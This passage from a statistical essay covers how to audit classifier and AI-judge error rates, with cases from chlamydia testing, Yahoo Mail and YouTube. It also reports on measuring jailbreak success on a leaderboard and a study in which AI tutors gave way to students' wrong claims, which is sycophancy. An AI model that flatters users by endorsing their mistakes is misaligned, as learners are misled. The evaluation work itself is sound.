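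The miss rate matters because the leaderboard counts a jailbreak as "universal" only if the evaluator scores it a success on at least 75% of the requests in some field. If the evaluator missed 23.6% of successes evenly, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fail to qualify. Timm and colleagues accept that they may have undercounted jailbreaks, but argue that this does not affect the comparison between models.

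The 23.6% miss rate is also unweighted, although the sample deliberately over-represents flagged responses. Among the Grok and Gemini responses, 188 of the 194 flagged ones and 58 of the 206 unflagged ones were jailbreaks. If the evaluator flagged, say, a fifth of all these models' responses, weighting the sample to match would give a miss rate of about 54%.

### Why measured agreement can only rise

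When there are only two possible labels, re-examining a disagreement can end in two ways. If the reviewer keeps the label, nothing changes. If the reviewer reverses it, the new label matches the classifier's verdict and the disagreement becomes an agreement. Nothing the reviewer decides can count against the classifier. Suppose reviewers reverse a of the false negatives and b of the false positives. Recall then goes from TP/(TP + FN) to

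(TP + b)/(TP + b + FN − a)

and precision from TP/(TP + FP) to (TP + b)/(TP + FP). Neither can fall. Careless reviewing has the same effect as careful reviewing: if all 600 original labels had been right, every slip by a second reader among the 84 would still have improved the evaluator's score.

If people exactly as reliable as the first labellers re-read all 600 responses, the evaluator should, on average, agree with them just as often, on 86% of responses. About 18 agreements would have to become disagreements to offset the 18 disagreements that became agreements. The team re-read only the disputed responses, so it counted the changes that raised agreement and missed those that would have lowered it.

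The team's double labelling suggests that such losses exist. A second person labelled 120 of the 600 responses, and the two sets of labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.80. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and at this value two readers differ on roughly one response in ten. At that rate they would differ on about 60 of the 600, but only 18 labels were reversed among the disputed responses. About 40 more reversals may be missing from the undisputed responses, though an estimate from 120 responses is rough.

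Far fewer reversals would cancel the improvement. If reviewers reversed 18 of the 516 agreements (3.5%), agreement would fall back to 86%. If they found 17 jailbreaks among the 330 original true negatives, the miss rate would rise back to 28.5%.

The new labels for the 84 responses are probably still better than the old ones, and they are worth using to correct labels or see what the evaluator tends to miss. But they aren't evidence that the evaluator's error rates are lower than the first comparison indicated.

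### Discrepant analysis in tests for chlamydia

Medical laboratories met this problem in the 1990s, when they began to replace older chlamydia tests with tests that detect the bacterium's genetic material. The new tests were often positive where the older test was negative. Researchers settled these disagreements by running a third test on only the disputed samples, then recalculated the new test's accuracy, a procedure that became known as discrepant analysis. Alula Hadgu objected to it in *The Lancet* in 1996, and William Miller analysed its bias in 1998.

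To see the bias, suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are infected. Both tests detect 66 of them, only the new test detects 19, only the older test detects three, and both miss 12, perhaps because the swab picked up too little material. The new test also wrongly flags 18 healthy patients, while the older test flags none. A perfect third test then correctly classifies the 40 patients on whom the two tests disagree.

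| Measure of the new test | Against the older test | After resolving the 40 disputes | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 66/69 (95.7%) | 85/88 (96.6%) | 85/100 (85.0%) |
| Precision | 66/103 (64.1%) | 85/103 (82.5%) | 85/103 (82.5%) |
| Share of results correct | 96.0% | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The estimated recall was already too high, and the third test raises it further because the 12 patients whom both tests missed never receive it. A more accurate third test would not help, since the one in the example makes no mistakes.

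The precision row shows why the practice had defenders. They replied that the older tests missed many infections, so a more sensitive test that correctly detected them was recorded as giving false alarms. In the example, the new test's uncorrected precision of 64% is far too low, and resolving the disagreements corrects it. The bias in recall also depends on how many infections both tests miss. With two shared misses instead of 12, true recall would be 94%, and the resolved figure would be only about two points too high. Giving every patient a third test would also cost far more than running 40 extra tests.

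The defence is strongest when the two tests work differently and so rarely fail on the same patient. It is much weaker for automated judges, because a vague or evasive answer can mislead both a language model and a person. Precision estimates are also unreliable if the classifier and the benchmark share false positives, as they did in the Kentucky cancer registry.

The practice outlived the criticism. In *Prevalence of Chlamydia infection among women visiting a gynaecology outpatient department* (2010), researchers compared their own genetic test with an antibody stain on 274 samples. The genetic test was positive on 24 samples that the stain had marked negative, and negative on four that the stain had marked positive. A third method confirmed infection in 11 of the 24 and in all four of the others. This raised the genetic test's precision from 71% (59 of 83) to 84% (70 of 83) and its recall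 from 94% to 95%, while the stain's recall fell from 100%, which it had by definition, to 85%. Nobody applied the third method to the 246 samples on which the two tests agreed. (The paper gives 191 samples as negative on both tests, but that is the number negative on the genetic test; 187 were negative on both.)

*A retrospective evaluation of the Euroarray STI-11 multiplex system* (2023) reports a similar comparison for a test that covers eight sexually transmitted infections. The laboratories used a third test to settle 52 disputed results, and it agreed with the new test in 34 of them. They ran the third test on the same DNA preparation, so it could repeat any error caused by losing or contaminating DNA during extraction.

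Other researchers avoid re-examining only the disagreements. Some of the studies reviewed in *Evaluation of the performance of nucleic acid amplification tests (NAATs)* (2019) ran every test on every patient and counted a patient as infected if, for example, at least two of four tests were positive. This treats agreements and disagreements alike, but each test's result then counts towards the standard used to judge it. *Comparing urine samples and cervical swabs for Chlamydia testing* (2010) instead applied latent class analysis to all the results from 603 patients. This method treats infection as unknown and estimates each test's error rates from the overall pattern of results. In its usual form it assumes that the tests err independently, so shared errors can bias its estimates as well.

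### What reviewers should see

Blinding addresses a separate problem, which is that reviewers who know a model flagged an answer, and can read its reasons, may be swayed by a persuasive explanation or resist it because they distrust machines. Timm and colleagues removed both influences by hiding the model's verdict and the original label, but their reviewers still saw only cases where the two disagreed.

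In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash look for hallucinations, meaning claims that the source article does not support, in two collections of news summaries. When the two models and the existing label did not all agree, two of the authors decided the case after seeing the label and both models' explanations. They reviewed all 41 such cases in one collection, QAGS-C, and 100 of 242 in the other, SummEval. Where both models disagreed with the label, the reviewers sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases in QAGS-C and 55 of 63 in SummEval.

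If the two adjudicators could not settle a case by discussion, it was decided by majority vote, with one vote each for the original label, the two models and the two adjudicators. The models' answer was therefore adopted whenever they agreed with each other and the adjudicators were split. Atasoy and colleagues also took every unanimous label as correct. On QAGS-C, measured accuracy rose from 86.0% to 90.2% for GPT-5 Mini and from 87.7% to 96.2% for Gemini. GPT-5 Mini gained 16 cases from reversed labels but lost six in which the adjudicators preferred Gemini's answer. The reversals may well include many real labelling errors, but the design can't separate these from cases in which a model's explanation swayed the adjudicators, which Atasoy and colleagues suspect can happen.

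A review can be blind and still include cases where the classifier and the benchmark agree. Dobrovolskyi (2026), in *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model*, tested a program that sorts documents into seven categories, such as medical records, credentials and safe material. Two reviewers labelled 200 of the test documents, including ones on which the program and the benchmark agreed, without seeing either label. The program and the benchmark differed on 25 documents. After a second look at 18 borderline cases, the reviewers attributed 15 of these disagreements to the benchmark and ten to the program.

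If the program had been right on all 15, and on every document where it matched the benchmark, its accuracy on the 200 would have risen from 87.5% to 95%. All 200 were read blind, and Dobrovolskyi reports a lower accuracy of 90.8% on the 195 documents left after removing five ambiguous ones, which means 18 errors rather than ten. The extra errors have two likely explanations. With seven categories, the benchmark and the program can choose different wrong categories, so a benchmark error does not prove the program right. The blind reading may also have exposed errors on documents where they agreed. The 60% share of benchmark errors should not be applied to the full test sets. At its published accuracy, the program would disagree with the benchmark on about 11 of 200 documents, so this subset probably contained unusually many hard cases.

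Reviewers reversed 21% of the disputed labels in the blind jailbreak review, and much larger shares in the review of summaries. That gap can't measure the effect of blinding, because the tasks and the quality of the original labels also differed. To measure that effect, a study would need to show the model's verdict to a random half of the reviewers.

### Weighting a sample of the agreements

The remedy for the hidden errors is to review a random sample of agreements and weight the results up to the whole group. Suppose N items include A agreements, and reviewers who read every disagreement reverse d of them. If they also read m random agreements and reverse r, the corrected share of items on which the classifier is right is

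[A(1 − r/m) + d]/N

For the jailbreak evaluator, N is 600, A is 516 and d is 18. If reviewers read 100 of the agreements and reversed five, the estimate would be 84.7%, with a range of roughly 79% to 87%, compared with the uncorrected figure of 86.0% and the published 89.0%. Sampling true positives and true negatives separately is better because errors in the two cells affect precision and recall differently.

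Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, took such a sample but did not weight it. They tested whether AI tutors give up a correct explanation when a student pushes back, for example by saying "My notes say" the opposite or asking not to be told again that they are wrong. Two language models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, acted as tutors and also judged 4,529 tutor replies. Claude flagged 634 replies as sycophantic, meaning that the tutor had endorsed or obscured the student's mistake, while GPT-5.2 flagged 120.

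The judges disagreed on 530 replies. The authors reviewed all of these and found 520 sycophantic. They also reviewed a random sample of 100 replies on which the judges had agreed. Two were unusable. Both judges had passed the other 98, but the authors found ten of them sycophantic.

The published sycophancy rate is 14.1%, or 639 replies. It includes the ten from the audit as ten replies, although each of the 98 audited replies stands for about 40 others. The weighted calculation is as follows:

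| Judges' verdicts | Replies | Reviewed | Found sycophantic | Estimated sycophantic replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreed | 530 | 530 | 520 | 520 |
| Both passed the reply | 3,890 | 98 | 10 | 397 |
| Both flagged the reply | 109 | 0 | not reviewed | 109, if all are correct |
| Total | 4,529 | 628 | 530 | 1,026 |

The weighted estimate is 1,026 of 4,529, or about 23%. The Wilson interval for ten in 98 is 5.6% to 17.8%, which puts the overall rate between about 19% and 29%. On these figures, the tutors gave way in nearly one reply in four, whereas Kasneci and Kasneci put the rate at one in seven. They do warn that disagreement between the judges understates the uncertainty, and the correction is possible because they report the ten reversals. Their paper does not describe any blinding, so part of the difference may be due to a stricter standard they applied.

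### When the label and the judge answer different questions

Reviewing all four cells can also reveal that a benchmark label measures the wrong thing. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, studied systems that answer questions from supplied passages. They planted one false claim in each set of passages, for example by changing a 48% rise in basketball attendance to 35%. Three models wrote answers from the altered passages, then all three judged every answer against the original passages. The benchmark label recorded whether an answer had adopted the planted claim, but the judges had to flag any factual error.

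One person reviewed 88 of the verdicts. The cell sizes below are sums of the published counts for the 275 sets of passages that passed all validation checks.

| Cell | Verdicts | Reviewed | What the reviewer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives | 209 | 25 | 22 other real errors, 2 wrong labels, 1 unclear case, no false alarms |
| True negatives | 878 | 31 | all 31 correct |
| True positives | 1,139 | 23 | 21 correct, 1 right verdict for a wrong reason, 1 wrong label |
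| False negatives | 232 | 9 | 6 real misses, 3 wrong labels |

In one case counted as a false positive, the answer avoided the planted claim but credited the US securities regulator with a lease-accounting rule that the source attributed to a different body, so the judge was right to flag it. The judges' precision is 84% when measured against the labels, but it could be close to 100% for the task they were actually given.

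The same change of definition makes the true negatives more important. An answer that avoided the planted claim could contain another error that the judge missed, and it would still be counted as a true negative. The reviewer found no such errors in 31 true negatives, and Selvam and Ghosh use the rule of three to get an upper limit of about 10%. That limit assumes every true negative was equally likely to be reviewed, but they capped the number of cases from each type of answer. Off-topic or unusable answers make up 581 of the 878 true negatives but only 11 of the 31 reviewed. Finding no errors in those 11 is compatible with an error rate of nearly a quarter in that group. Selvam and Ghosh rightly describe the review as a way to find out why the apparent false positives arose, not as an estimate of how common false alarms are.

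### Dividing reviews between agreements and disagreements

*AB/BA analysis* (Petegrosso, Baderdinni and colleagues, 2022), a paper by speech researchers at Amazon, compares an old and a new version of the program that listens for a smart speaker's wake word. According to the paper, people need to label only the recordings on which the versions disagree to decide which version is better, because a mistake that both make adds equally to both error counts. To learn the actual error rate of either version, people must label agreements too.

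They proposed Neyman allocation for this, the same rule that divides reviews among the four cells. In their example, the versions disagree on 10% of recordings, and the error rate is 20% among the disagreements and 5% among the agreements. Multiplying each group's share by its standard deviation gives 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.040 for the disagreements and 0.9 × 0.218 = 0.196 for the agreements. The disagreements therefore get 0.040/0.236, or 17% of the labels, and the agreements get 83%.

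Petegrosso and colleagues also calculate that this split needs 24% fewer labels than a simple random sample for the same precision. That figure assumes an overall error rate of 8%, but their own numbers imply 6.5% (0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 5%), which reduces the saving to about 8%. The 17% share for disagreements is correct, and it is well above the 10% that disagreements would make up in a random sample.

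The rule would have changed the tutoring review far more. The authors ruled the same way on 98% of the disagreements, so a small sample would have been enough to estimate that rate. Leaving aside the replies that both judges flagged, Neyman allocation would have assigned about 36 of the 628 reviews to disagreements and 592 to replies that both judges passed. The overall sycophancy rate would then have a margin of about two percentage points either way, instead of a range from 19% to 29%. However, nearly 500 disputed replies would have no human label, which matters if the aim is to correct each one.

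## Yahoo Mail: how many flagged and unflagged emails to label

The reviews described so far started from existing labels, so reviewers could list the apparent false negatives and read them. Yahoo Mail had no labels for new mail. Its classifiers sort incoming emails into categories such as finance, travel, invoices and reservations, some of which make up less than 1% of the mail. The company wanted to check the classifiers every two weeks or every month and estimate precision and recall to within 5 percentage points. Human editors had to label every email in the check, and they could select emails only by whether a classifier had flagged them.

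Shang, Langlois and colleagues (2023), in *Precision/Recall on Imbalanced Test Data*, worked out how many of each the editors should label. They begin with an illustrative random sample of 5,000 emails:

| | Truly positive | Truly negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 138 true positives | 22 false positives | 160 |
| Not flagged | 108 false negatives | 4,732 true negatives | 4,840 |

Precision is 138/160, or 86.3%, with a margin of 5.3 points either way. Recall is 138/246, or 56.1%, with a margin of 6.2 points. Both margins are wider than the target, even though the editors have read 5,000 emails.

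### Estimating recall from two separate samples

Sampling the flagged and unflagged emails separately gives better estimates from the same number of labels. Let k be the number of flagged emails divided by the number of unflagged ones, counted over all the mail. The team can compute k from the classifier's output without labelling anything. In the example, k is 160/4,840, or 0.033.

The oversampling ratio s is the sampling rate for flagged emails divided by the rate for unflagged ones. At s = 1 every email has the same chance of selection, and at s = 2 a flagged email is twice as likely to be selected as an unflagged one. If the editors label n₁ flagged and n₀ unflagged emails, then n₁/n₀ = ks.

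Now let π₁ be the share of flagged emails that are truly positive, which is the precision, and π₀ the share of unflagged emails that are truly positive. For each unflagged email there are k flagged ones, so true positives and false negatives occur in the ratio kπ₁ to π₀. Therefore

recall = kπ₁/(kπ₁ + π₀) = 1/(1 + π₀/(kπ₁))

The example has 0.0285 true positives (0.033 × 0.8625) and 0.0223 false negatives for every unflagged email. Recall is 0.0285/0.0508, or 56.1%, as before.

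Since k is a known number, the only uncertainty in recall comes from the ratio π₀/π₁. Estimates of a ratio tend to be skewed, so Shang and colleagues calculate the interval for its logarithm, u = ln(π₀/π₁), which is closer to a normal distribution. The variance of the estimate is approximately

Var(u) = 1/(n₁Ω₁) + 1/(n₀Ω₀)

where Ω stands for the odds, π/(1 − π). Ω₁ is the number of true positives per false positive among the flagged emails, here 138/22, or 6.27. Ω₀ is the number of false negatives per true negative among the unflagged emails, here 108/4,732, or 0.023. Each term is the squared relative error of one estimated share, and the terms add because the two samples are independent.

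To get a 95% interval for recall, the team calculates u plus and minus 1.96 standard errors and puts both values into the recall formula. The margin is approximately 1.96 × R(1 − R) × √Var(u), where R is recall.

### The best split for recall

With a fixed total of labels, moving one label from the unflagged emails to the flagged ones lowers the first term of the variance by about 1/(n₁²Ω₁) and raises the second by about 1/(n₀²Ω₀). The best split is where these two changes are equal, which happens when n₁/n₀ = √(Ω₀/Ω₁). Since n₁/n₀ is also ks, the best oversampling ratio is

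s* = (1/k)√(Ω₀/Ω₁)

A small Ω₀ means that missed emails are rare among the unflagged ones, so the editors must label many unflagged emails to find enough missed ones, which lowers s*. A large Ω₁ also lowers s*, because nearly all flagged emails are then correctly flagged and a few labels are enough to estimate the precision. The factor 1/k converts the ratio of labels into a ratio of sampling rates.

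For the example, √(0.0228/6.27) is 0.0603, and dividing by 0.033 gives an s* of about 1.82. Flagged emails should therefore have nearly twice the sampling rate of unflagged ones. But there are so few of them that this means only 284 flagged emails and 4,716 unflagged ones. About 94% of the labels still go to unflagged mail, compared with 97% in a simple random sample. (The same formula produced the split of 17 flagged and 483 unflagged items in the earlier example of Neyman allocation.)

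The next table applies the formulas of Shang and colleagues to several ways of dividing 5,000 labels between flagged and unflagged emails. The margins are plus or minus the number of percentage points shown.

| Design | Flagged | Unflagged | Margin for precision | Margin for recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample, ignoring the known k | 160 | 4,840 | 5.3 | 6.2 |
| Equal sampling rates, using the known k (s = 1) | 160 | 4,840 | 5.3 | 4.8 |
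| Best split for recall (s = 1.82) | 284 | 4,716 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| s = 5 | 709 | 4,291 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| s = 10 | 1,242 | 3,758 | 1.9 | 5.2 |
| Equal numbers | 2,500 | 2,500 | 1.3 | 6.4 |

Nearly all the improvement in the recall estimate comes from using the known k. In a simple random sample, the balance of flagged and unflagged emails varies by chance, which adds error to the estimate. Using the true k removes that error without extra labelling. Moving from equal sampling rates to the best split then narrows the margin of error for recall by only about 0.05 of a point.

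Oversampling matters much more for precision, which improves with every extra flagged email. Going from s = 1 to s = 5 halves the margin for precision and widens the margin for recall by about a tenth of a point. Shang and colleagues therefore recommend generally oversampling flagged items. However, labelling equal numbers of flagged and unflagged emails goes too far, giving a worse estimate of recall than the original random sample did.

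### Labels needed for a margin of five points

Shang and colleagues also planned reviews for three classifiers typical of those in production. They first found the plan that needs the fewest labels to estimate recall to within 5 points, then checked that it included enough flagged emails to estimate precision to within 5 points too. The last column of the table gives the size of the simple random sample that would meet both targets if the team ignored k.

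| Precision and recall | k | s used | Flagged | Unflagged | Total | Simple random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.79 and 0.67 | 0.046 | 1.51 | 307 | 4,410 | 4,717 | about 6,550 |
| 0.86 and 0.56 | 0.033 | 1.85 | 265 | 4,340 | 4,605 | about 7,720 |
| 0.90 and 0.66 | 0.458 | 1.00 | 141 | 306 | 447 | about 805 |

The second classifier is the one in the worked example, and its s differs slightly from 1.82 because of rounding. To estimate its recall from a simple random sample, the editors would need 0.56 × 0.44 × (1.96/0.05)², or about 379, truly positive emails. Only 4.9% of the mail is positive, so they would have to read about 7,720 emails. To estimate precision, they would need about 185 flagged emails, which would mean reading a random sample of about 5,790.

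Once the team uses the known k, it needs about 4,700 random emails for recall but 5,790 for precision, so precision determines the sample size. Oversampling the flagged emails removes that constraint and reduces the total to 4,605. The full plan saves 40% of the labels, and well over half of that saving comes from knowing k.

The third classifier flags almost a third of the mail. The formula would give it an s* of about 0.4, so flagged emails should have the lower sampling rate. Shang and colleagues set s to 1 whenever this happens. Setting s to 1 suits this classifier, because estimating precision alone requires 139 flagged emails.

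Even with these savings, very rare categories need too many labels to be practical. If the second classifier flagged only one email per thousand unflagged ones, with the same precision and recall, the best plan would need about 141,000 labels, 99% of them for unflagged mail. For categories this rare, a team has to divide the unflagged mail further, as YouTube does with classifier scores.

A company with many classifiers can also share labels between them. If editors mark every category as they read, one random sample of mail can serve all the classifiers, because the emails in it that a classifier didn't flag are a random sample of all the emails that classifier didn't flag. *Estimating Precisions for Multiple Binary Classifiers Under Limited Samples*, by Tripathi, Jagannathan and Dhamodharaswamy, describes a similar method for flagged items. When two classifiers flag many of the same items,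 the method reuses the labels from the overlap and draws new items mainly from those that only the second classifier flagged. In the paper's simulations, this reduced the sample needed for the second classifier by a third on average.

### When the intervals can be trusted

Shang and colleagues tested their intervals on simulated data with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.7 or 0.9. They used 5,000 labels when k was 1/20 and 10,000 when it was 1/100, and set s to 1, 2 or 5 in each case. For each of the 12 combinations, they drew 1,000 samples and counted how often a nominal 95% interval contained the true value. The log-scale interval for recall contained it in 93.6% to 96.1% of samples, depending on the combination.

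The ordinary interval for precision had coverage between 92.7% and 95.8%. Coverage was worst at k = 1/100 and s = 1, where the sample contained about 100 flagged emails and only about ten false positives. The normal approximation needs at least five or ten items in each of the four cells. For smaller counts, Shang and colleagues suggest using an exact interval, or adding two successes and two failures before applying the usual formula.

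The simulations never had fewer than about nine expected false negatives, because the researchers doubled the number of labels for the rarer class. The simulations therefore don't support using the recall interval in a much smaller review. With 500 labels instead of 10,000, a k of 1/100, a recall of 0.9 and equal sampling rates, the editors would find no false negatives about six times in ten. Estimated recall would then be 100%, and the log-scale interval would not exist, because zero has no logarithm.

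Medical researchers have the same problem when they correct a test's estimated recall to account for patients whose diagnosis nobody verified. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* reports problems with these corrections when the data contain few false negatives, and recommends verifying enough patients with negative tests to find an adequate number of false negatives. In one example, researchers had verified only 97 of the 6,745 patients with negative tests.

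Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, confirmed in simulations that the ordinary interval is unreliable when there are fewer than 50 cases and the true rate is high. The Agresti–Coull interval, which adds two successes and two failures, contained the true rate about 95% of the time or more, but it requires slightly more labels. For a precision of 0.9 and a margin of 5 points, Anglin gives 145 flagged items, compared with 139 by the ordinary formula.

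All these calculations assume that the emails are independent, but a classifier that misclassifies one booking confirmation from an airline will probably misclassify the next one too. For texts by the same person, Anglin multiplies the variance by about 1 + ρ(B − 1), where B is the average number of texts per person in the sample and ρ is the correlation between results for the same person. If the 265 flagged emails in the second plan came from senders with ten emails each, and ρ were 0.1, as in Anglin's simulations, they would give only about as much information as 139 independent emails. The margin for precision would then grow from 4.2 points to 5.8.

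### Planning without knowing precision and recall

The formula for s* depends on the precision and recall that the review is supposed to estimate. Yahoo had results from tests before each classifier's launch. To allow for uncertainty in such results, Shang and colleagues use beta distributions, a standard way to express uncertainty about a proportion, for π₁ and π₀, and minimise the variance expected in the next review. In the worked example, this changed s* only from 1.823 to 1.821. This was an easy test, since even their least certain starting distributions were equivalent to more than 15,000 earlier labels.

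A bigger risk is that the classifier or the mail has changed since the earlier test. An outdated value of s matters little, because the margin for recall changes slowly with s. The total number of labels needed is more sensitive to such changes. The margin is proportional to R(1 − R), and for a given k and precision, the share of missed emails in the unflagged pile is proportional to (1 − R)/R. The number of labels needed is therefore roughly proportional to R³(1 − R), which is largest at a recall of 75%.

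The second classifier needs about 6,100 labels in that worst case. If the team used the plan for 56% recall and true recall were 75%, the 4,605 labels would give a margin of 5.8 points instead of 5. A team that can roughly estimate precision but not recall can budget for the worst case.

The team can also label a pilot sample first and use the results to plan a second stage. A pilot of 100 flagged and 1,000 unflagged emails from the second classifier would contain about 22 missed emails. That is enough to choose a sensible s, but the 95% interval for the miss rate would still run from 1.5% to 3.3%. Depending on the true rate, the full review would need about 3,200 to 5,700 labels, including those from the pilot. The team should recalculate the margin as the second stage proceeds.

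Much smaller pilots work when the team can choose items by their true label. For checking an AI judge, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) suggest in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* a pilot of about ten answers that people have marked correct and ten marked incorrect. The results are used to decide how to divide the remaining labels between the two kinds. Yahoo's editors couldn't select missed emails this way, and a sample of ten unflagged emails from the second classifier would include a missed one only about one time in five.

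In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) studied pilots as a way for social media companies to report recall under European Union law. In the pilot, they labeled the same number of items in every stratum. They then added one imaginary positive and one imaginary negative to each stratum, so that one with no observed positives would stay in the second stage. Finally, they calculated the ideal allocation and added labels wherever the pilot fell short of it.

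Their simulation used a keyword filter for toxic comments that missed two-thirds of them. Pilot allocation needed fewer labels than an equal split, and the best practical designs saved up to half the labels that random sampling required. With too many strata, however, the pilot wasted labels by using more in some strata than the ideal allocation would have.

Wei and colleagues also labelled 400 visible comments in each of six Reddit forums to see how many personal attacks the moderators had missed. From these pilots they calculated that stratified samples would need 15% to 42% fewer labels than random ones. Only six of the 400 comments in r/legaladvice were attacks. Wei and colleagues assume that every comment the moderators removed there was an attack, and they report a moderation recall of 84%, with an interval from 81% to 86%. That interval is much too narrow, because six attacks in 400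 comments are compatible with a recall from about 70% to 92%. Stratification would narrow that range only a little.

Instead of having two stages, a team can revise the allocation after every batch. Bennett and Carvalho (2010), in *Online Stratified Sampling*, developed a method of this kind for classifiers of web pages. It needed about 20% fewer labels on average to estimate precision equally well, but they do not report a saving for recall. Their patent application for Microsoft, *Online Stratified Sampling for Classifier Evaluation* (2011), sets out the steps:

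1. Divide the items into strata by classifier score.
2. Draw a batch, using Neyman allocation with the current estimates of the standard deviations.
3. Label the batch and recalculate the estimate and its standard error.
4. Repeat until the standard error is small enough, in one version twice in a row.

Requiring two successes makes it less likely that one lucky batch will end the review too soon. It is a weak safeguard for recall, because several batches in a row may contain no missed emails. Also requiring a minimum number of observed false negatives, such as ten, would help.

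Yu, Zhai and Sra (2019) proved in *Near Optimal Stratified Sampling* that a team loses little precision in the long run by estimating the strata's standard deviations as it labels. They compared the variance of an estimated average, such as a classifier's error rate, with the variance under the ideal allocation. With n labels, the excess shrinks roughly as 1/n², while the variance itself shrinks only as 1/n. This holds whether the team estimates the standard deviations from a single pilot or updates them continuously. The paper's continuous method adds a margin to each estimated variance, with a larger margin for strata with few labels, so that it keeps sampling a stratum where it has not yet found any errors. The proof assumes that no stratum's variance is close to zero, an assumption that the unflagged mail for a rare category nearly violates.

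Marsigli and Lopez de Haro's objection to Neyman allocation for live classifiers is weaker for a service like Yahoo Mail, which repeats its review at least once a month. Each review provides the estimates needed to plan the next, so only the first has to rely on a pilot or a pre-launch test.

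## YouTube: sampling by classifier score and distance from the threshold

Yahoo's plan needs too many labels for very rare categories because it treats all unflagged emails alike. The classifier's scores can narrow the search, because an item that scored just below the threshold is much more likely to be a missed positive than one that scored near zero.

YouTube uses scores in this way to estimate what share of its videos violate each of its policies, such as those on nudity, harassment and spam. Liu described the method in *Estimating the prevalence of rare events*, a 2019 post on a blog run by Google data scientists.

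### The square-root rule

By McGrath and Burke's formula, a random sample needs about 100 violating videos to estimate their share to within 20% of its value. If one video in 1,000 breaks a rule, reviewers would have to watch about 100,000 videos to find that many. For the YouTube policies that are broken less often, random samples usually contained no violations.

Suppose instead that YouTube groups its videos by classifier score. A group of N videos with a low violation rate g and n reviews adds about N²g/n to the variance of the estimated total, and one more review lowers this by about N²g/n². As in Yahoo's plan, the best allocation of reviews makes this reduction equal in every group. N√g/n is then the same in every group, so the sampling rate n/N is proportional to √g.

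A group with 100 times the violation rate of another should therefore get ten times the sampling rate. If YouTube wants to estimate the share of views that go to violating videos, the sampling rate should also rise in proportion to a video's views, much as Pinterest reviews more of its widely seen content.

Neyman allocation makes the sampling rate proportional to √(g(1 − g)), which is the square-root rule's √g multiplied by √(1 − g). That extra factor is 0.995 at a violation rate of 1% and 0.95 at 10%, so the two rules give almost the same sample for rare events. They differ more for flagged items, most of which may be positive. The sampling rate under the square-root rule keeps rising with g, while under Neyman allocation it peaks at g = 0.5 and then falls, because labels vary little in a group that is nearly all positive.

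### An example with 99,000 unflagged items

In an invented collection of 100,000 items, a classifier has flagged 1,000 and left 99,000 unflagged. The unflagged items fall into three bands by score:

| Distance below the threshold | Items | Positive rate | Missed positives | Size × standard deviation | Share of reviews under Neyman allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 2,000 | 10% | 200 | 600 | 17% |
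| Middle | 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 995 | 28% |
| Far | 87,000 | 0.05% | 43.5 | 1,945 | 55% |

The square-root rule would give the three bands 18%, 28% and 54% of the reviews. It would sample items near the threshold at about 13 times the rate of items far from it, but the far band is so large that it would still get more than half of the reviews.

The next table compares several ways to allocate 1,000 reviews. The standard errors are for the estimated number of missed positives (the true number is about 344). They omit the small correction for sampling without replacement.

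| Design | Near | Middle | Far | Positives found on average | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 20 | 101 | 879 | 3.5 | 184 |
| Bands in proportion to size | 20 | 101 | 879 | 3.5 | 179 |
| Neyman allocation | 170 | 281 | 549 | 20 | 112 |
| Equal numbers | 333 | 333 | 333 | 37 | 124 |
| In proportion to expected positives | 582 | 291 | 127 | 61 | 184 |

Neyman allocation cuts the standard error from 184 to 112, so estimates from 1,000 reviews are as precise as those from about 2,700 random ones. Nearly all of that gain comes from sampling the bands at different rates, because sampling every band at the same rate barely reduces the error.

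The last row shows why the rule takes a square root. Sampling each band in proportion to the positives expected there finds three times as many positives as Neyman allocation. But the estimate is no more precise than one from a random sample, because so few reviews go to the far band that a single positive found there would represent nearly 700 others. That design is better for finding examples of misses, while Neyman allocation is better for estimating how many there are. An equal split is a reasonable compromise here, since it finds nearly twice as many positives as Neyman allocation with a standard error only 11% larger.

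If the team spent all 1,000 reviews near the threshold, it would find about 100 positives and could estimate that band's total very precisely. But it would overlook the other two bands, which contain 143.5 of the 343.5 positives the classifier missed (42%). If 770 of the 1,000 flagged items are truly positive, recall is 770/1,113.5, or 69%, but an estimate based only on the near band would be 770/970, or 79%.

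YouTube's own results are similar in size. Liu reports that the method more than tripled the number of violating videos in the sample and narrowed the confidence interval by more than 30%, about as much as doubling a random sample would. Tripling the positives in a random sample would narrow the interval by about 42%. Each positive adds less precision under unequal sampling because some positives have much larger weights than others, so the target of 100 positives is too low for this kind of sample.

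In the example, estimating the missed positives to within 20% takes about 21,600 reviews in a random sample. Sampling by score band with Neyman allocation reduces that to about 8,100, which is still a large number.

### Turning scores into violation rates

Both rules require the violation rate at each score, but a classifier's raw score is often a poor estimate of it. Developers usually train rare-event classifiers on data with extra positives, which inflates the scores. If half of the training examples are positive but only 1% of real items are, a raw score of 0.5 means about a 1% chance of violation, and a raw score of 0.9 means about 8%.

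YouTube therefore estimates the rates from earlier reviews. Liu writes that the team can either fit a smooth curve, such as a logistic regression of the reviewers' verdicts on the score, or sort the scores into a few buckets and count the violations in each. Either way, it has to weight the old reviews because earlier samples also over-represented high scores.

A bucket with no past violations gets no new reviews, just like a stratum whose pilot found nothing. A curve avoids this by extending the pattern from higher scores, but its estimates are guesses in the region with the least data. The rates also change over time, because people who want to post banned videos learn which ones the classifier fails to catch. To account for this, YouTube can use only recent reviews or give older ones less weight.

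### How many strata, and where to divide them

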